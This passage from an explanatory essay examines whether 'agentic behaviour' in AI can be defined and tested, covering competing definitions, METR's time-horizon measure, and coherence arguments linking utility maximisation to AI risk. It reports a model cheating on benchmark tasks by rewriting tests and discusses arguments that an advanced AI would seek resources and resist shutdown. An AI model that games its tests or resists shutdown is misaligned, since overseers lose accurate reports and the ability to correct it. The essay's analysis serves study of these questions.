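# What "agentic behaviour" means in AI, and whether it can be defined precisely and tested

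## The question and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, people call a system "agentic" when it pursues goals with some independence. The first chatbots answered a prompt and then stopped. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes their successors as systems that browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects.

A single model can work in both ways. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) had Anthropic's language model Claude Fable write a ten-page rhyming poem about a haircut in which every word starts with the letter s. Mollick also asked it for a map on which a reader picks a city and sees how far a traveller can get in a given time. The model worked on the map for several hours on its own. It started other models to look up travel times, and they collected more than 2,200 flights along with rail timetables. Meanwhile it wrote and tested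 the code for the map and kept notes on its progress. Most people who use the word "agentic" would apply it to the map-building but not to the poem-writing. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) makes the same distinction when it excludes ChatGPT alone but includes a system that conducts a whole literature review from one research query.

Since the model is the same in both cases, "agentic" might only describe the set-up, which includes tools and hours of running time in one case and neither in the other. Some definitions cover only the set-up. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. This definition suited a study of usage records, and anyone can check whether a system meets it, but it doesn't mention goals, so a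 program that used its tools to send random messages would count as an agent. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". But he explains "to achieve a goal" as meaning that the loop has a stopping condition, so a model instructed to roll a die until it shows six would also count.

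In practice, people mean more than this. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (2026), Willison describes asking the model why a stray scrollbar had appeared on a page, leaving the desk, and returning to find it opening browser windows to investigate, which nobody had told it to do. Willison commented that the model will use almost any trick it knows to reach its goal. Levine observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was *trying* to do. Describing a system this way implies a prediction about its behaviour. If the browser had been unavailable, a system trying to find the cause of the scrollbar would probably have looked for it some other way, which we could not predict from a list of its tools. The question here is whether anyone can make the extra claim, that the system is pursuing a goal, precise enough to test.

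The question matters in practice. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that as systems grow more capable, success at a task becomes weaker evidence of the system's goal, because a system with a quite different objective could behave helpfully for as long as that served its objective. The word "agent" also causes confusion, because people use it for a system that calls tools, one that independently pursues an objective over many steps, and one that adapts its behaviour over time. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that these call for different evaluations.

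### The loop of observation and action

The proposals for making the claim precise share a few terms, which a toy example can introduce. A robot moves around a building with three rooms, A, B and C, each with a door to the other two. At each step it observes which room it is in, then either stays or moves to another room. The full sequence of observations and actions in one run is called a *history*, or trajectory. With three choices at each step, a ten-step run that starts in A has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories.

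A *policy* is the rule that gives the system's action for each situation it can face. One policy for the robot is "if in A or B, move to C; if in C, stay". Another is to go from A to B to C and back to A, repeatedly. A policy can involve chance, as when the robot picks among its three options at random, and it can depend on the past ("move to C, unless you have been there already"). A policy specifies more than any single history shows, so an observer who sees the robot go from A to C and stay there does not learn what it would have done in B.

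The same terms apply to language models. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each word or word-fragment that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A *scaffold* is the software around the model that carries out the commands in its text and adds the results to that text, so the results affect what the model writes next.

The programming tutorial *What is an agent?*, which calls the scaffold a "harness", gives an example in which a user asks the model to delete all the csv files in a folder. The model first outputs a request to list the files. The scaffold runs that command and adds the result, five file names, to the conversation. The model then outputs a deletion command for each of the two csv files. The scaffold executes them and reports success, and the model writes a closing message to the user. The observations are the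 user's request, the file list and the reports of success, and the actions are the commands. If the user asks for a joke instead, the same model produces the joke and the exchange ends after one step.

### Outcomes, rewards and utilities

To say that a policy serves a goal, we need a way to write the goal down. A *reward function* does this by giving a number at each step. Suppose the robot gets 1 for every step that ends in room C and 0 for every other step. Over ten steps from room A, the policy of moving to C and staying there collects 10, and the random policy collects 3⅓ on average. Circling is far more orderly than the random policy but collects slightly less, at 3.

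Reward functions come from reinforcement learning, a training method that adjusts a system to increase its total reward. Levine warns that a system trained to maximise a reward often does not seek that reward once in use, especially when its surroundings differ from those of training. The reward function specifies what the trainers scored, so it is not a reliable guide to the trained system's goal, if it has one.

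A *utility function* gives a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred ones. The person applying the theory chooses what counts as an outcome, which could be the room in which the robot finishes, the number of steps it spent in C, or the entire history. For example, a utility function might give 1 to any run in which the robot visits all three rooms and 0 to every other run. The circling robot then gets 1, and the robot that moves from A to C and stays there gets 0, because it never enters B. No reward that depends only on the current room adds up to this utility function, because the utility depends on which rooms the robot visits over the whole run. Much of what follows depends on this freedom to choose what counts as an outcome.

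Actions often have uncertain results. *Expected utility maximisation* means choosing the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o), where the sum runs over the outcomes o. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry without it has 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

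The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. If the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8, the walker ranks the outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it. So someone who sees the walker set out without an umbrella cannot tell why. The walker may have the second set of utilities and expect rain, or have the first set and think rain less likely than not. Levine makes the general point that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a picture of the world.

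Philosophers also disagree about what a utility function is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), some take it to correspond to a real quantity, such as strength of desire, and others regard it as a convenient way to represent preferences. Claims about machines can be read in the same two ways. "The robot maximises its time in C" may describe something about the robot's workings, perhaps a target room stored in its memory, or it may just summarise how the robot moves. A summary of this kind is always possible, because any behaviour fits some utility function.

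### What a precise and testable definition requires

A precise and testable definition of agentic behaviour must meet four conditions. It must let us decide whether any system described in enough detail behaves agentically. Some possible observation must be able to show that a system does not. Different testers must reach the same result for the same system. The result must also reflect more than the system's ability.

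One person sees the circling robot as patrolling and another sees it as stuck in a loop, and the everyday meaning of "agentic", "acts in pursuit of goals with some independence", gives them no way to settle it. A verdict on whether a system is agentic may be a number instead of a yes or a no, as long as the description of the system determines it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague concept with an exact one *explication*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists exactness as one condition among several, including similarity, which keeps the new concept from missing the context that mattered in the old one. For example, "changes rooms at least once every three steps" is exact enough to give a verdict on every robot, but nobody would accept it as a definition of "agentic" because it is too unlike the everyday meaning.

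How much the description must contain depends on what it is for. Suppose two robots both move to room C and stay there. One follows a table with three entries, while the other stores a target room and works out a route from a map. Their policies are identical in this building, so a definition based only on policies cannot distinguish them. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that such definitions are circular, because they treat behaviour as the mark of agency by default, though the processes behind it may differ entirely. This objection is serious for anyone who wants to make claims about how the robot works. It matters less for predicting the robot's next move, at least until a door is locked and the two robots start to behave differently.

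Researchers in other sciences also demand that a test be able to give a negative verdict. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which deals with living and synthetic systems, asks how one could detect, compare, perturb and falsify claims about agency. "This robot's goal is to be in C" meets that standard, since a robot that can stay in C but keeps leaving it counts against the claim. But the tester might respond by changing the goal to "visit C now and then", and after the next mismatch to "make exactly the moves it made". No observation could then count against the claim, because it only restates the robot's record of moves.

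Testers may struggle to agree when a definition leaves its most important choices unstated. In the dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI), for example, competing definitions can give opposite answers about the same system, as Aguilera Briones (2026) shows in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. The phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions, and those choices largely decide the answer. Aguilera Briones proposes a scheme for scoring such definitions but acknowledges that independent raters still need to test it, since only its author has applied it so far.

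The example of the three-room robot depends on similar unstated choices. One tester might consider three candidate goals (being in A, being in B and being in C) and conclude that the circling robot pursues none of them. Another tester, whose list also includes "visit every room in turn", would conclude from the same observations that the robot does pursue a goal. The definition must therefore either fix the list of goals or make each verdict relative to a list that the tester states.

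Tests of agentic behaviour can easily measure ability by mistake. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a well-known measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR states that this measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a system can act by itself. The time a system actually runs is no better a sign of goal pursuit, because a more capable model may finish the same work sooner, as Anthropic notes about its own measurements. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) argue that performance on a task is better evidence of capability than of *goal-directedness*, the degree to which behaviour is aimed at an outcome. Most of the models they tested could estimate the height of a block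 fairly well from repeated noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in building a tower.

Two more robots illustrate the difference. The first has poor wheels, so only one in ten of its attempts to change rooms succeeds. It tries to reach C at every step until it gets there, and then it stays. If each step that ends in C scores 1, this robot scores about 4.1 on average over ten steps from A. The second has perfect wheels but sits in A for five steps before moving to C and staying there, so it scores 5. A test based only on the score would rank the idle robot as more goal-directed.

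## How "agentic" is used for AI products, research and policy

People who call an AI system agentic may mean that it is a language model that has tools and runs in a loop, that it has features such as independence or planning to some degree, or that it pursues goals. People can easily confuse these meanings. For example, a coding product counts as agentic software because it can run commands, and a buyer may then assume that it will keep working on a problem until it finds a solution, which is a separate claim that someone would have to check.

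Textbooks mixed these uses long before language models existed. Bent (2025) recounts in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook described an agent as operating on its own, perceiving its surroundings, persisting for a long time, adapting to change, and creating and pursuing goals. In the same year, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. Under the weak notion, an agent acts on its own, interacts with other agents, responds promptly to what it perceives, and takes the initiative in pursuing its goals. The stronger notion adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. They also worried that "agent" might become a "noise term".

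### Definitions by kind of software

Four systems are enough to show how far the current definitions differ:

- a thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21;
- a chatbot without tools, which can only write replies;
- a fixed workflow, in which a program passes each customer e-mail to a language model, the model labels it "refund" or "repair", and the program sends the matching form letter;
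- a coding agent, which receives a bug report, reads the files, edits them and runs the tests until they pass.

In 2024 Anthropic defined agents as systems in which large language models (LLMs) "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". In the same year LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, defined an agent as a system that "uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application", meaning the order in which a program's steps run. Bent quotes both definitions as evidence of confusion, and they do classify the workflow differently. It fits LangChain's definition at one point, where the model's label determines which letter is sent. It doesn't fit Anthropic's, because a programmer laid down every step in advance. Anthropic's 2026 wording, an AI system with tools that let it take actions, doesn't mention who directs the steps, so the workflow would fit that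 definition if sending a letter counts as using a tool.

All of these definitions are easy to apply, because anyone with access to the code can see what the model controls. Of the other three systems, they all include the coding agent and exclude the thermostat and the chatbot.

### Graded features

Researchers who write about policy have mostly preferred profiles. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to treat agency as something a system either has or lacks. They list four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

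- *Underspecification* is how far a system can accomplish a goal that people give it without their spelling out the method.
- *Directness of impact* is how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- *Goal-directedness* is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning* is how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead.

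Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text, whereas a more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic.

The thermostat scores well on two of the four characteristics. It heats the room without human intervention, and it acts as if it had been designed to keep the temperature between 19 and 21. But it has no underspecification, since its designer fixed the method completely, and it does no planning. The chatbot is nearly the opposite, because it can write an essay without instructions about how, but a person has to read the essay before anything else happens. Chan and colleagues don't weight the characteristics, so the list doesn't determine which of the two is more agentic. They do say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, since the robots work within the confines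 of the factory and affect only the product they are making. This is odd under a graded definition, because such a robot should score well above zero on at least two of the four characteristics.

OpenAI's 2023 paper on governing agentic systems, by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues, defines agenticness as the degree to which a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". The definition has four components: goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. The thermostat would score near the bottom because it has one simple goal in a simple environment. Since the definition depends on what a system can achieve, it partly measures ability. A coding agent that worked on a bug all night and failed would score lower because it failed.

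Bent combines a threshold with a profile. To count as an agent at all, a system must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, it must pursue objectives through planning over several steps, and it must keep a representation of its surroundings that persists between interactions. Systems that pass then get a level (threshold, intermediate or advanced) on each of five dimensions:

- *environmental interaction*, which runs from a fixed set of actions to new combinations of tools in unfamiliar settings;
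- *goal-directed behaviour*, from one narrow objective to abstract goals that the system forms for itself;
- *temporal coherence*, the upkeep and use of memory over time;
- *learning and adaptation*, improvement with experience;
- *autonomy*, operation without constant guidance, including recovery from errors.

A standard robot vacuum cleaner meets Bent's threshold, with intermediate marks for temporal coherence and autonomy, because it stores a map and returns to its charger. Simple chatbots fail, and the thermostat and the workflow would too, since neither plans. Bent calls language models with tools an "edge case". They qualify if they show real impact, clear representations of state, and goal-directed behaviour "beyond simple pattern matching". Bent gives no test for that last condition, and the coding agent's status depends on it. The threshold is also not entirely consistent. Bent excludes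 old-fashioned expert systems partly because they don't learn, yet counts the vacuum cleaner as an agent even though it doesn't improve with experience.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want a notion of agency that is independent of intelligence. They propose three dimensions as a starting point. *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and decision habits across tasks, for instance by holding to one standard of quality whatever the job needs. *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of stopping to ask. *Goal persistence* is how far it keeps pursuing a goal past obstacles, changing its approach when the first one fails. Boddy and Joseph have language-model systems in mind, but their dimensions can also be applied to the thermostat. It is perfectly rigid and runs without asking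 for input, but it has no second approach to try if the boiler breaks. The coding agent would try something else, but it may well be less rigid than the thermostat, since it adopts each user's preferences. Boddy and Joseph count more rigid preferences as more agency, whereas Bent requires goals that adapt to the environment. Distinguishing goals from preferences could reconcile the two views, but neither paper makes that distinction.

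| System | Anthropic's 2024 definition | LangChain's definition | Bent's threshold | Clearly present on the list by Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | no | no | directness of impact, goal-directedness |
| Chatbot without tools | no | no | no | underspecification |
| Fixed workflow | no | at one step | no | directness of impact |
| Coding agent | yes | yes | depends on how it is built | underspecification, planning, and directness if nobody approves its edits |

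Goal-directedness appears in the last column only for the thermostat. The list gives no objective for the other three systems, so someone would have to specify one before testing them for goal-directedness.

### Which features anyone can measure

Directness of impact is probably the easiest feature to score. An auditor can count how many of a system's actions took effect without a person's approval, and Peter Cihon and colleagues proposed in 2025 to measure autonomy by inspecting a system's code. Chan and colleagues define underspecification and long-term planning and give examples, but they offer no procedure for scoring either. Bent assigns levels by judgement, calls the ratings illustrative, and lists quantitative metrics as future work. Other researchers have developed formal measures of goal pursuit, but none of these three lists uses one.

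Boddy and Joseph come closest to specifying an instrument. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights fitted to predict some property. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to read a chatbot's internal representation of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and they could change that representation by altering the activations. Boddy and Joseph propose to do the same for their three dimensions. One probe would score the system on, say, goal persistence. A second would supply a direction, v, in the space of activations. A controller would then replace the activations, h, with h + αv, adjusting α until the score reached a chosen target between −1 and 1. They call this an "agency slider".

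They have not yet tested the approach, and they say it needs validation. It also faces a difficulty that the earlier work did not. A user's age has a right answer, which the people training the probe can specify. To train a probe for persistence, somebody has to label example scenarios as more or less persistent, so they need a way to tell persistence from mere repetition before the probe exists. The probe could then apply that person's judgement quickly and consistently, but it couldn't show that the judgement was right.

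### The time horizon

Boddy and Joseph argue that benchmarks for AI agents mix up intelligence and agency. One of their examples is METR's time horizon, a well-known measure of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model on each task six times, inside a scaffold, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t. The curve has the form

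P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls off and h is the horizon, since P is one half when t equals h. With b = 1 and a horizon of two hours, the model would succeed on a third of four-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour ones. Real results are lumpier. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

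METR's latest figures are in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR needed longer tasks for the update because only 31 of the 228 tasks in its old suite took people eight hours or more, even after it had enlarged the suite from 170 tasks in January 2026.

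The growth rate of METR's time horizons is less uncertain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in how long tasks take people at every stage of the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

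A long horizon is some evidence of agentic behaviour. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide the problems among themselves. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A system that kept losing track of its objective would do badly on such tasks.

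But the task's author supplies the objective, and the score records only whether the system met it. A program that held a recorded solution to every task in the suite would have an unlimited time horizon, but few people would say it was pursuing a goal. When a model fails, the score doesn't show whether it couldn't do the task or stopped trying. The method also works best where a computer can check the answer. For the November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of them useful.

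A case from June 2026 shows how much a measurement can depend on what its author counts as success. METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 if the runs with cheating are excluded, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Suppose that a model, asked to repair a program, rewrites the test so that the broken program passes. It has failed at "repair the program" and succeeded at "make the test pass". Either score could be correct for its purpose, but neither shows which goal the model was pursuing, which someone would want to know when deciding whether to trust it.

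### Whether to drop the word or settle for a profile

Bent argues that the word has become too diluted, starting with two papers from the same 2024 conference. Both use the word in their titles, but the agents in one are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while those in the other are controllers that learn hide-and-seek by reinforcement learning. A benchmark for one kind of agent would reveal little about the other. Benchmark designers each build in their own idea of what agents are, so their results are hard to compare, and the confusion spreads from researchers to journalists and then to policymakers. Bent wants to redefine the term. One could go further by dropping it and stating which tools a system has, how long it runs and who approves its actions. This would usually be an improvement for a buyer comparing products, but the question of whether a system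 is trying to do something would remain under another name.

Others think a graded profile is all that policy needs. Chan and colleagues wrote theirs to anticipate harm, and they insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from the people who build it. Many harms can be described without an account of goals. If the e-mail workflow sends ten thousand customers the wrong letter, the problem is that nobody checked the letters, which is covered by directness of impact. Boddy and Joseph would let regulators set limits by sector. A system in critical infrastructure might be allowed high goal persistence but only low rigidity and little independence. Insurers could also charge more for systems with more agency.

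This is convincing for features that an inspector can read off a system's permissions and logs. It is much less convincing for the behaviour that led Boddy and Joseph to propose limits, which includes deception and resistance to being shut down. Two coding agents could have the same tools and the same persistence while one aimed to fix the bug and the other aimed to get a passing score. Their profiles would match until the two aims called for different actions. A regulator needs to know each agent's aim to tell them apart, and this is where the lists help least. Chan and colleagues ask only whether a system acts as if someone had built it for "a particular quantifiable objective", and they put no limit on what the objective may be. The robot that circles rooms A, B and C fits this description, because it acts just as if someone had built it to maximise the number of times it visits them in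 that order.

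## Why any behaviour can be described as maximising a utility function

A short proof shows that we can find an objective to fit any system, including the circling robot, a robot that wanders at random, and a robot that never leaves room A.

### One run, then a whole policy

Suppose the robot starts in A and takes three steps. It has three possible actions at each step, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sequences of actions. If every move succeeds, each sequence produces exactly one history, which we can write as the room the robot is in after each step. Few people would see a purpose in the history B, A, A, in which the robot goes to B, returns to A and stays there.

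One utility function gives 1 to B, A, A and 0 to the other 26 histories. The robot scored 1, the highest possible value, so its behaviour maximised this function. The argument doesn't depend on which history occurred, so it works for each of the other 26 too. An observer can choose the function this way only after the run is over, so it doesn't help to predict any of the three moves.

Suppose instead that the observer knows the whole policy, and that the doors stick, so each attempt to change rooms succeeds with probability ½. The policy is "try for C until you get there, then stay". Over three steps, the robot may reach C on its first, second or third attempt, or never, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. A utility function can assign 1 to these four histories and 0 to every history in which the robot departs from this policy. The policy's expected utility is then ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1. A robot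 that tries the door once and gives up if it sticks gets 1 only when the first attempt works, so its expected utility is ½.

For the general case, write a history as o₁a₁o₂a₂…oₙaₙ, where each o is an observation and each a is the action that follows it. For any deterministic policy π, let

U(history) = 1 if aₜ = π(o₁a₁…oₜ) at every step t, and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π gets a utility of 1 whatever it observes, and no history has a utility above 1, so no policy has a higher expected utility. A system that departs from π with probability p has an expected utility of 1 − p. So π is the only optimal policy, apart from policies that differ from it only in situations that never arise.

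The function doesn't mention room C. It gives 1 even to the run in which all three attempts fail and the robot is still in A, because the robot followed its policy there too. So the construction doesn't use the robot's obvious candidate for a goal.

If the utility is given as rewards at each step, the rewards must stop for good after the robot first departs from the policy. Otherwise, departing from the policy can produce a higher total than following it. Suppose that entering B ends the run, and that the policy is to go from A straight to B but to stay put if ever in C. If each step that matches the policy is worth 1, a robot that follows the policy gets a total of 1. A robot that goes from A to C gets 0 for that step and then 1 for each of the two steps it stays there, for a total of 2.

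In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues describe a reward function that checks the whole history in this way. It rewards a system every few steps if and only if the system's history belongs to H, the set of histories in which it behaves as people want. They argue that if H isn't empty, there is a reward function whose best policies produce only behaviour from H. They call the example trivial and turn to harder problems, such as whether a learned model could represent that reward function and whether people could teach it with a reasonable amount of feedback.

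### Policies that involve chance

A robot that picks each move at random produces each of the 27 sequences with probability 1/27. Under the function that gives 1 to B, A, A, its expected utility is only 1/27. The reason is general. The expected utility of a random policy is a weighted average over the deterministic policies that it mixes, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it:

EU(mixture) = Σ pᵢ × EU(πᵢ) ≤ the largest EU(πᵢ).

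The two sides are equal only if every policy in the mixture ties for best. So the random robot is optimal only if the utility function gives all 27 sequences the same value, and under that function every other robot is optimal too.

So the result is weaker for random policies. Some utility function always makes a random policy optimal, but none makes it the only optimal policy, because an expected utility maximiser may be indifferent to tossing a coin but never strictly prefers it. Which utility functions fit a policy also depends only on which actions it sometimes takes, not on how often it takes them. If one robot in A goes to C nine times in ten and otherwise to B, and another does the reverse, the same utility functions fit both.

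This assumes that the policy can depend on the past. A robot without a memory or a clock can sometimes do better by choosing at random. Suppose a robot starts in A, and a two-step run is worth 1 if it stays there on the first step and moves to B on the second, and 0 otherwise. A robot that always makes the same choice in A gets 0, while one that tosses a fair coin between staying and moving gets ½ × ½ = ¼ on average. With a memory or a clock, the robot could stay on the first step and move on the second, which would get 1 without a coin.

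An observer can also remove the randomness by redescribing the system. If the robot's moves come from an electronic die, the observer can treat the die's readings as part of what the robot observes. The policy is then "do what the die shows", which is deterministic, and the earlier construction again makes it the only best policy.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Machine learning researchers ran into a similar problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Arora and Doshi (2018) define as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

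Suppose the robot's reward depends only on its current room, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Let V(A) be the total discounted reward the robot collects from room A onwards if it keeps to its policy, and define V(B) and V(C) likewise. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition for the policy to be optimal. The reward in the current room cancels out because the robot receives it whatever it does next, so each move must lead to at least as much future value as any alternative.

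If the policy is to go to C and stay there, and the doors work, then V(C) = r(C) + γV(C) and V(A) = r(A) + γV(C), where r is the reward in a room. So V(C) − V(A) = r(C) − r(A), and the same holds for B. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when C has at least as high a reward as A and B. A reward of 1 or 1,000 in C and 0 elsewhere meets this condition, and so does a reward of 0 in every room. With a reward of 0 everywhere, all the values are 0, so every policy is optimal, in this building or anywhere else. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions "just silly", although they fit any behaviour.

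The circling robot's moves are optimal only if V(A), V(B) and V(C) are each at least as large as the other two. The three values must therefore be equal, and so must the rewards.

Ng and Russell add a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit the observed policy. It favours those under which departing from that policy would lose the most reward. This excludes the zero reward for the robot that heads for C. But the rule is the researchers' assumption, and the robot's behaviour gives no evidence for it.

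### The argument from coherence to goals

The result became important in AI safety because people had drawn alarming conclusions from the claim that an advanced AI would maximise a utility function. Their argument starts from *coherence*, meaning consistency among choices. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. This person would pay a little each time to swap an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear and the pear for an apple, ending up with the original fruit and less money. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*.

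In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a related theorem. If someone's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, one of which rules out circles like this one, then the person chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah sets out an argument that used to be common:

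1. By hypothesis, people will build superintelligent agents.
2. A superintelligent agent will follow the principles of rationality, so its preferences will meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
3. An observer can therefore model it as an expected utility maximiser.
4. It will therefore pursue subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, and this will be disastrous for people.

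Some philosophers reject the second step. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem only concerns how to represent preferences that meet its conditions, and doesn't show that an agent who violates those conditions will lose anything. Money-pump arguments are supposed to show that, but they rest on substantive assumptions, and the essay argues that a crucial one is probably false.

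Even a working money pump exploits only someone who cares just about which fruit they hold at the end. A person who cares about the whole history might enjoy making three trades and think them worth the money. Grace gives the example of an airline that sells someone a flight to Paris and then a flight home. The customer has paid to end up where they started, but they haven't been exploited, because they wanted some time in Paris. If outcomes can be whole histories, no series of trades can prove that someone's preferences are circular.

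Shah's own objection is to the move from step 3 to step 4, and its main example is a robot that just twitches because a random number generator drives its motors. The robot maximises the utility function that gives 1 to exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else, so step 3 is true of it. But it doesn't gather resources or resist being switched off, so step 4 is false of it and doesn't follow from step 3. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have good reason to protect its power supply. This robot doesn't, because if its motor burns out at noon, the matching utility function gives 1 to the history in which that happens.

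Shah's objection relies on an intuitive notion of "goal-directed", but as AI Impacts notes, the reasoning works for any definition that excludes some behaviour. If someone insisted that twitching is goal-directed too, the term would also apply to rocks, and being goal-directed would be no reason for alarm.

Shah doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be harmless, and accepts in the same comments that if a system cares about things, and those things are fairly simple, the rest of the argument "goes through fine". But the theorem doesn't establish that a system cares about anything, and Shah thought it questionable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, did. The assumption may well hold for systems whose developers reward them for finished work, since such training tends to weed out policies that go round in circles, but supporting that claim requires evidence about training.

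### Whether the description helps anyone predict

In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Ronny Fernandez calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses the point. Knowing that the twitching robot maximises a function defined by its own twitches does not help predict its next twitch. Fernandez compares this to explaining an event by saying "the lady down the street is a witch; she did it".

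Someone could predict a chess program's next move by working through its source code on paper, but it is much quicker to ask which move would help it win. Fernandez proposes calling a system goal-directed when treating it as an expected utility maximiser is the best way to predict it, or when the shortest program that predicts it treats it as one.

This makes coherence useful. If an observer knows a system's utility function better than its habits, the natural way to predict its behaviour is to imagine having that goal and ask what one would do. Fernandez applies this method to the exact state of the world that the twitching happens to bring about, written out in full without mentioning the robot. A planner that aimed at this state would have reason to seek more computing power to predict the results of its actions, and to avoid being switched off too early. The twitching robot and the planner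 maximise the same function, but only the planner chooses its actions by their effect on that function.

Shah replied that the proposal proves too much, because many people without technical training predict their laptops best by treating them as pursuing a goal, yet have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. Fernandez answered that the definition should also cover mice, which are agentic but not dangerous, and that the danger grows with the power of the optimiser in the observer's best model.

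That answer deals with the danger but not with the laptop example. An engineer who knows how the laptop works and a relative who doesn't would judge the same machine differently, and Fernandez accepts that the definition depends on the observer's abilities and purposes. The version based on the shortest program depends less on the observer, though it still depends on the choice of programming language.

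Another commenter objected that, in practice, finding out whether the maximiser model is the best one requires working out how the system behaves and comparing that with what various maximisers would do. Anyone who could do this for a proposed AI could probably find out whether it would deceive people without first asking whether it is goal-directed.

### Pressure towards coherence

Grace's objection is that Shah asks whether coherence logically excludes any behaviour, when the important question is whether it makes some behaviour more likely. A claim can leave every possibility open and still shift the odds. This is true in general, but it doesn't rescue the bare claim that a system maximises some utility function. Write M for that claim and b for any behaviour. By Bayes' rule,

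P(b given M) = P(M given b) × P(b) / P(M).

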